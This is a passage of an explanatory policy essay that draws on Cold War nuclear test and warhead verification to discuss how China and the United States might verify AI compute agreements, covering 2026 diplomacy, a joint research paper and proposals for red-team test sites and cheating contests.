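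The Soviet government wanted to rely on seismic measurements, but the Americans preferred CORRTEX, a method that required access to the test site. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and used electrical pulses to measure how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. A larger explosion crushes it faster.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's experts measure one of its nuclear tests on site, and both also recorded the seismic waves. The American test took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet one in Kazakhstan on September 14. Each side could compare the on-site and seismic measurements of the same explosion and see what foreign experts would do at a secret site.

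In June 1990 the two countries signed a protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. To address suspicion of the equipment, the protocol required the visiting team to bring two identical sets. The host chose which one the team would use and could examine the other.

The experiment is good evidence that rivals can agree on instruments, but weaker evidence that the instruments would have detected cheating, because each host knew which test the visitors would measure. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, so American teams never measured a Soviet test under the new protocol.

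### Confirm a warhead without seeing its design

Checking a nuclear warhead is more like checking a secret AI model. Inspectors want to know that a container holds a real warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation could reveal the warhead's design. In 1989, American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, measured the radiation from a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and could tell which nuclear materials the warhead contained.

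Researchers later put a sealed computer, called an *information barrier*, between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. Both sides still have to trust the computer, because it handles the secret measurement.

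In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the warhead's secret design. The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead to a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a real warhead would bring the total to 1,000, apart from small random variation. If a real warhead lets 700 neutrons through at one point, the host loads 300 there. The inspector sees the same total at every point and learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 750 neutrons through at that point would produce a total of 1,050.

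The host could try to load counts that match a fake. The inspector therefore asks for two loaded sets of detectors and randomly chooses which to use on the suspicious item and which on a warhead that both sides accept as real. A host that prepared one false set has a 50% chance of passing one round and about a 3% chance of passing five. Researchers tested the principle in 2016 on blocks of steel and aluminium, which contain no secret information.

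No treaty has used any of these systems to confirm that a warhead is real. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, let inspectors count covered warheads. They could use radiation detectors only on objects the host had declared non-nuclear, to confirm the declaration.

### Build equipment that neither side has to take on trust

Both sides should be able to study a device's full design and code, which is easier if the device is simple. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Glaser built a warhead detector around a 1970s processor. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, and its makers could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. A processor that old could run a power meter that takes two readings a second, but it could not hash the traffic on a modern data centre link.

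Even if a design is open, a particular device may not follow it. The parties can buy parts from a common stock, choose some at random to take apart and install the rest. As with chips, a random sample would probably reveal widespread tampering. But a spy may need only one altered sensor, and if the other side dismantled 20 out of 100, it would miss that sensor 80% of the time. The host therefore also has to control what each device can send out of the building.

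Joint construction lets engineers from both countries watch each step and seal the finished device together. It also teaches each side how the device might fail, so outside experts should then try to defeat it by hiding a violation, causing a false alarm against an honest operator and extracting secrets. A government that finds a flaw may be tempted to keep it secret for later use. Using several separate teams and rewarding them for reporting flaws would reduce that risk but not remove it.

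The first full trial should use material that neither side minds losing. In a 2009 exercise, Britain and Norway used radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. The countries reversed their real positions, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain the state without nuclear weapons. An AI trial could use a published model and public data on a small cluster. A Chinese team could try to hide a training run from American inspectors, then the teams could swap roles.

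### Where AI differs from nuclear testing

Deleting a model, unlike destroying a missile, achieves little if someone has kept a copy of its weights, so the equipment for checking AI has to be working before a forbidden run starts. It also has to work in data centres that may serve a hospital, a bank and an army in the same hour. The trial has to show that the sensors do not expose customers who are not part of the dispute.

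In 1988 each government owned its test site. But private companies own most AI data centres, so a government that wanted to admit foreign experts would need a law, a contract or the owner's consent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that American and Chinese developers also use large amounts of computing in third countries. Those countries would have to agree too.

AI equipment also becomes outdated faster. Rock carries shock waves the same way every year, but a software update can change a chip's power signal overnight. The parties would have to agree on a quick way to approve updates, or a sensor that passed every test could be useless a year later.

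### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI, but their public statements contain no verification terms. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington initially issued no matching statement.

China and the United States confirmed the dialogue during Xi Jinping's US state visit in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

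Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement, and compares them to Cold War *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but only if the country that had the incident chooses to report it.

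EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover tests of advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention such tests.

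Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention any way to check compliance. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

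The understanding would be very hard to verify as it stands. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and once of "major" operations, which could be very different rules. The evidence would be in secret command systems that no army wants to show a rival. Even with a log of human approvals, a rival could not tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or pressed a button within two seconds of the computer's advice. The understanding may still influence how each army designs its systems, but the other side cannot tell whether it has.

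### The joint paper of November 24

Researchers have gone further than their governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international AI safety, published the paper by Shih and colleagues, whose 12 authors include Chinese and Western scholars. They draw on past cooperation between China and the United States and argue that verification could help the two countries agree on more.

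The paper sorts the methods into three complementary approaches: *oversight-based*, *proof-based* and *infrastructure-based* verification. The next table places some familiar checks under these headings and adds what a suspicious government would have to accept.

| Approach | Checks that fit it | What the rival has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Audits, inspections and interviews | The people, and their access to the site |
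| Proof | Zero-knowledge proofs and cryptographic commitments | The mathematics and the code, which its own experts can examine |
| Infrastructure | Network taps, power sensors and chip features | The devices, their makers and the way engineers installed them |

Governments can start oversight sooner than other kinds of verification, but it reveals the most to foreigners. They are most likely to suspect hidden functions in infrastructure. So the paper's discussion of how to make verification research "mutually trusted" may matter as much as its list of methods.

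Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it shows that Chinese and Western experts can describe the problem in the same terms, which negotiators would otherwise have to agree on first.

Verification research may also be one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared research areas by whether cooperation could spread dangerous abilities or sensitive information, and found verification mechanisms among the suitable ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more modest start it calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would improve its own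 safety work and share limited information about new threats and ways of testing for them. This requires no inspections, but it would not let either side check whether the other was keeping a promise.

### Prepare and attack the equipment now

Lucid Computing runs a test site where experts try to break verification equipment. According to Amodo, which is building its own pilot, the site has racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster and a red team, a group hired to act as the attacker. A government funds the team, which has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so Lucid cannot restrict it to easy attacks or hide a bad result. Amodo's description dates from summer 2026 and gives no results. A Chinese or American official might ask which government funds the team, and would probably want to send one too.

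A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which does not represent the UN's official position, says that several countries would need to audit verification features in chips for hidden weaknesses and surveillance functions, according to the summary in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. The board expects some governments and companies to see verification as intrusive, and suggests jointly operated data centres as one answer. It favours tracking computing power first and adding verification hardware later. This order would give countries time to examine the devices, though tracking chips requires them to reveal where their computing power is.

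The Institute for Progress made 23 recommendations to the US government in 2026, partly in response to the July statement by AI company employees. It says that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would build shared test sites, because a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. It would later build a complete data centre with verification equipment, and intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the checks.

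Its most original proposal is a contest between teams, which might be companies or national AI institutes. Each team would get a cluster that draws less than a megawatt, enough for perhaps 700 H100s, and sign mock agreements with the others. A team could win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would measure how often the checks miss violations under realistic pressure, which laboratory tests cannot do when the methods of hiding violations are already known. The rules would also need a penalty for false accusations, or teams could gain by accusing everyone.

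The institute recognises that American involvement may make foreign governments trust the technology less. Ideally, other governments would take part in the research or at least observe it, but the institute considers speed more important for now. That is reasonable for early prototypes, but it becomes risky if the engineers settle the design before Chinese experts see it, because they would have to start again if Beijing rejected the device. The institute does recommend that the two governments use their dialogue to discuss which technologies they might use and who would operate them.

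### Political objections and replies

Many officials will object, with good reason, that inspections help spies. American agents did use the UN inspections in Iraq to spy. The usual answer is to limit what devices can report and what inspectors can access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking what came out. In March 1990 the Soviets moved three missiles past them without allowing the use of a newly installed X-ray machine, because the two sides still disagreed about how to operate it. They resolved the dispute, but it shows why the parties should agree on exactly what an instrument will reveal before they need it.

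Joint tests of equipment need not slow anyone, although some fear that talks will slow only the honest side. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept testing nuclear weapons while they prepared the 1988 experiment, and the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. That fear is more justified if a government holds back in the hope of an agreement, because the two years between the 1988 experiment and the protocol would be a long time in AI. A government could therefore set a deadline for the talks and refuse to limit its own developers until the checks were running.

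Governments could also use enforcement tools for surveillance. A tap that hashes traffic today might copy private messages after a software update, and a government could order that update without telling its rival or its citizens. Engineers can leave out the memory and outgoing connection that copying would require, and the two countries can require joint approval for any change. These safeguards protect people only if the devices a government installs at home are the ones that foreign experts examined. A government can spy on its own population without a treaty, but a treaty could give it a respectable excuse to install the equipment.

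The leading companies might benefit too. Suppose the checks cost every developer $5 million a year. That would add 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $5 billion on computing, but 25% to the costs of one that spends $20 million. Exempting small clusters and having cloud companies share the cost among their customers would help smaller developers. Neither measure addresses the complaint that a ceiling on training would lock in the leader's advantage, and China could make the same complaint about the United States. In a single report, the Institute for Progress recommends preparing for cooperation and also extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage. Beijing may conclude that the cooperation is meant to extend that lead.

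The hardest objection to answer is that the leaders may not want an agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Chinese leaders sound more willing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that favour coordination, including Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI wants an international halt, so it has an interest in finding such statements. It is also much easier for a government to make general statements than to open a data centre to inspection, which China has not publicly offered to do.

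Supporters of early research reply that leaders can change their minds faster than engineers can build and test a sensor. The history of the 1974 treaty supports them, since it had gone unratified for 14 years when the joint experiment helped to revive it. But early research may not be enough. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts made real technical progress in their work on warheads, but the governments let the project end without using the results.
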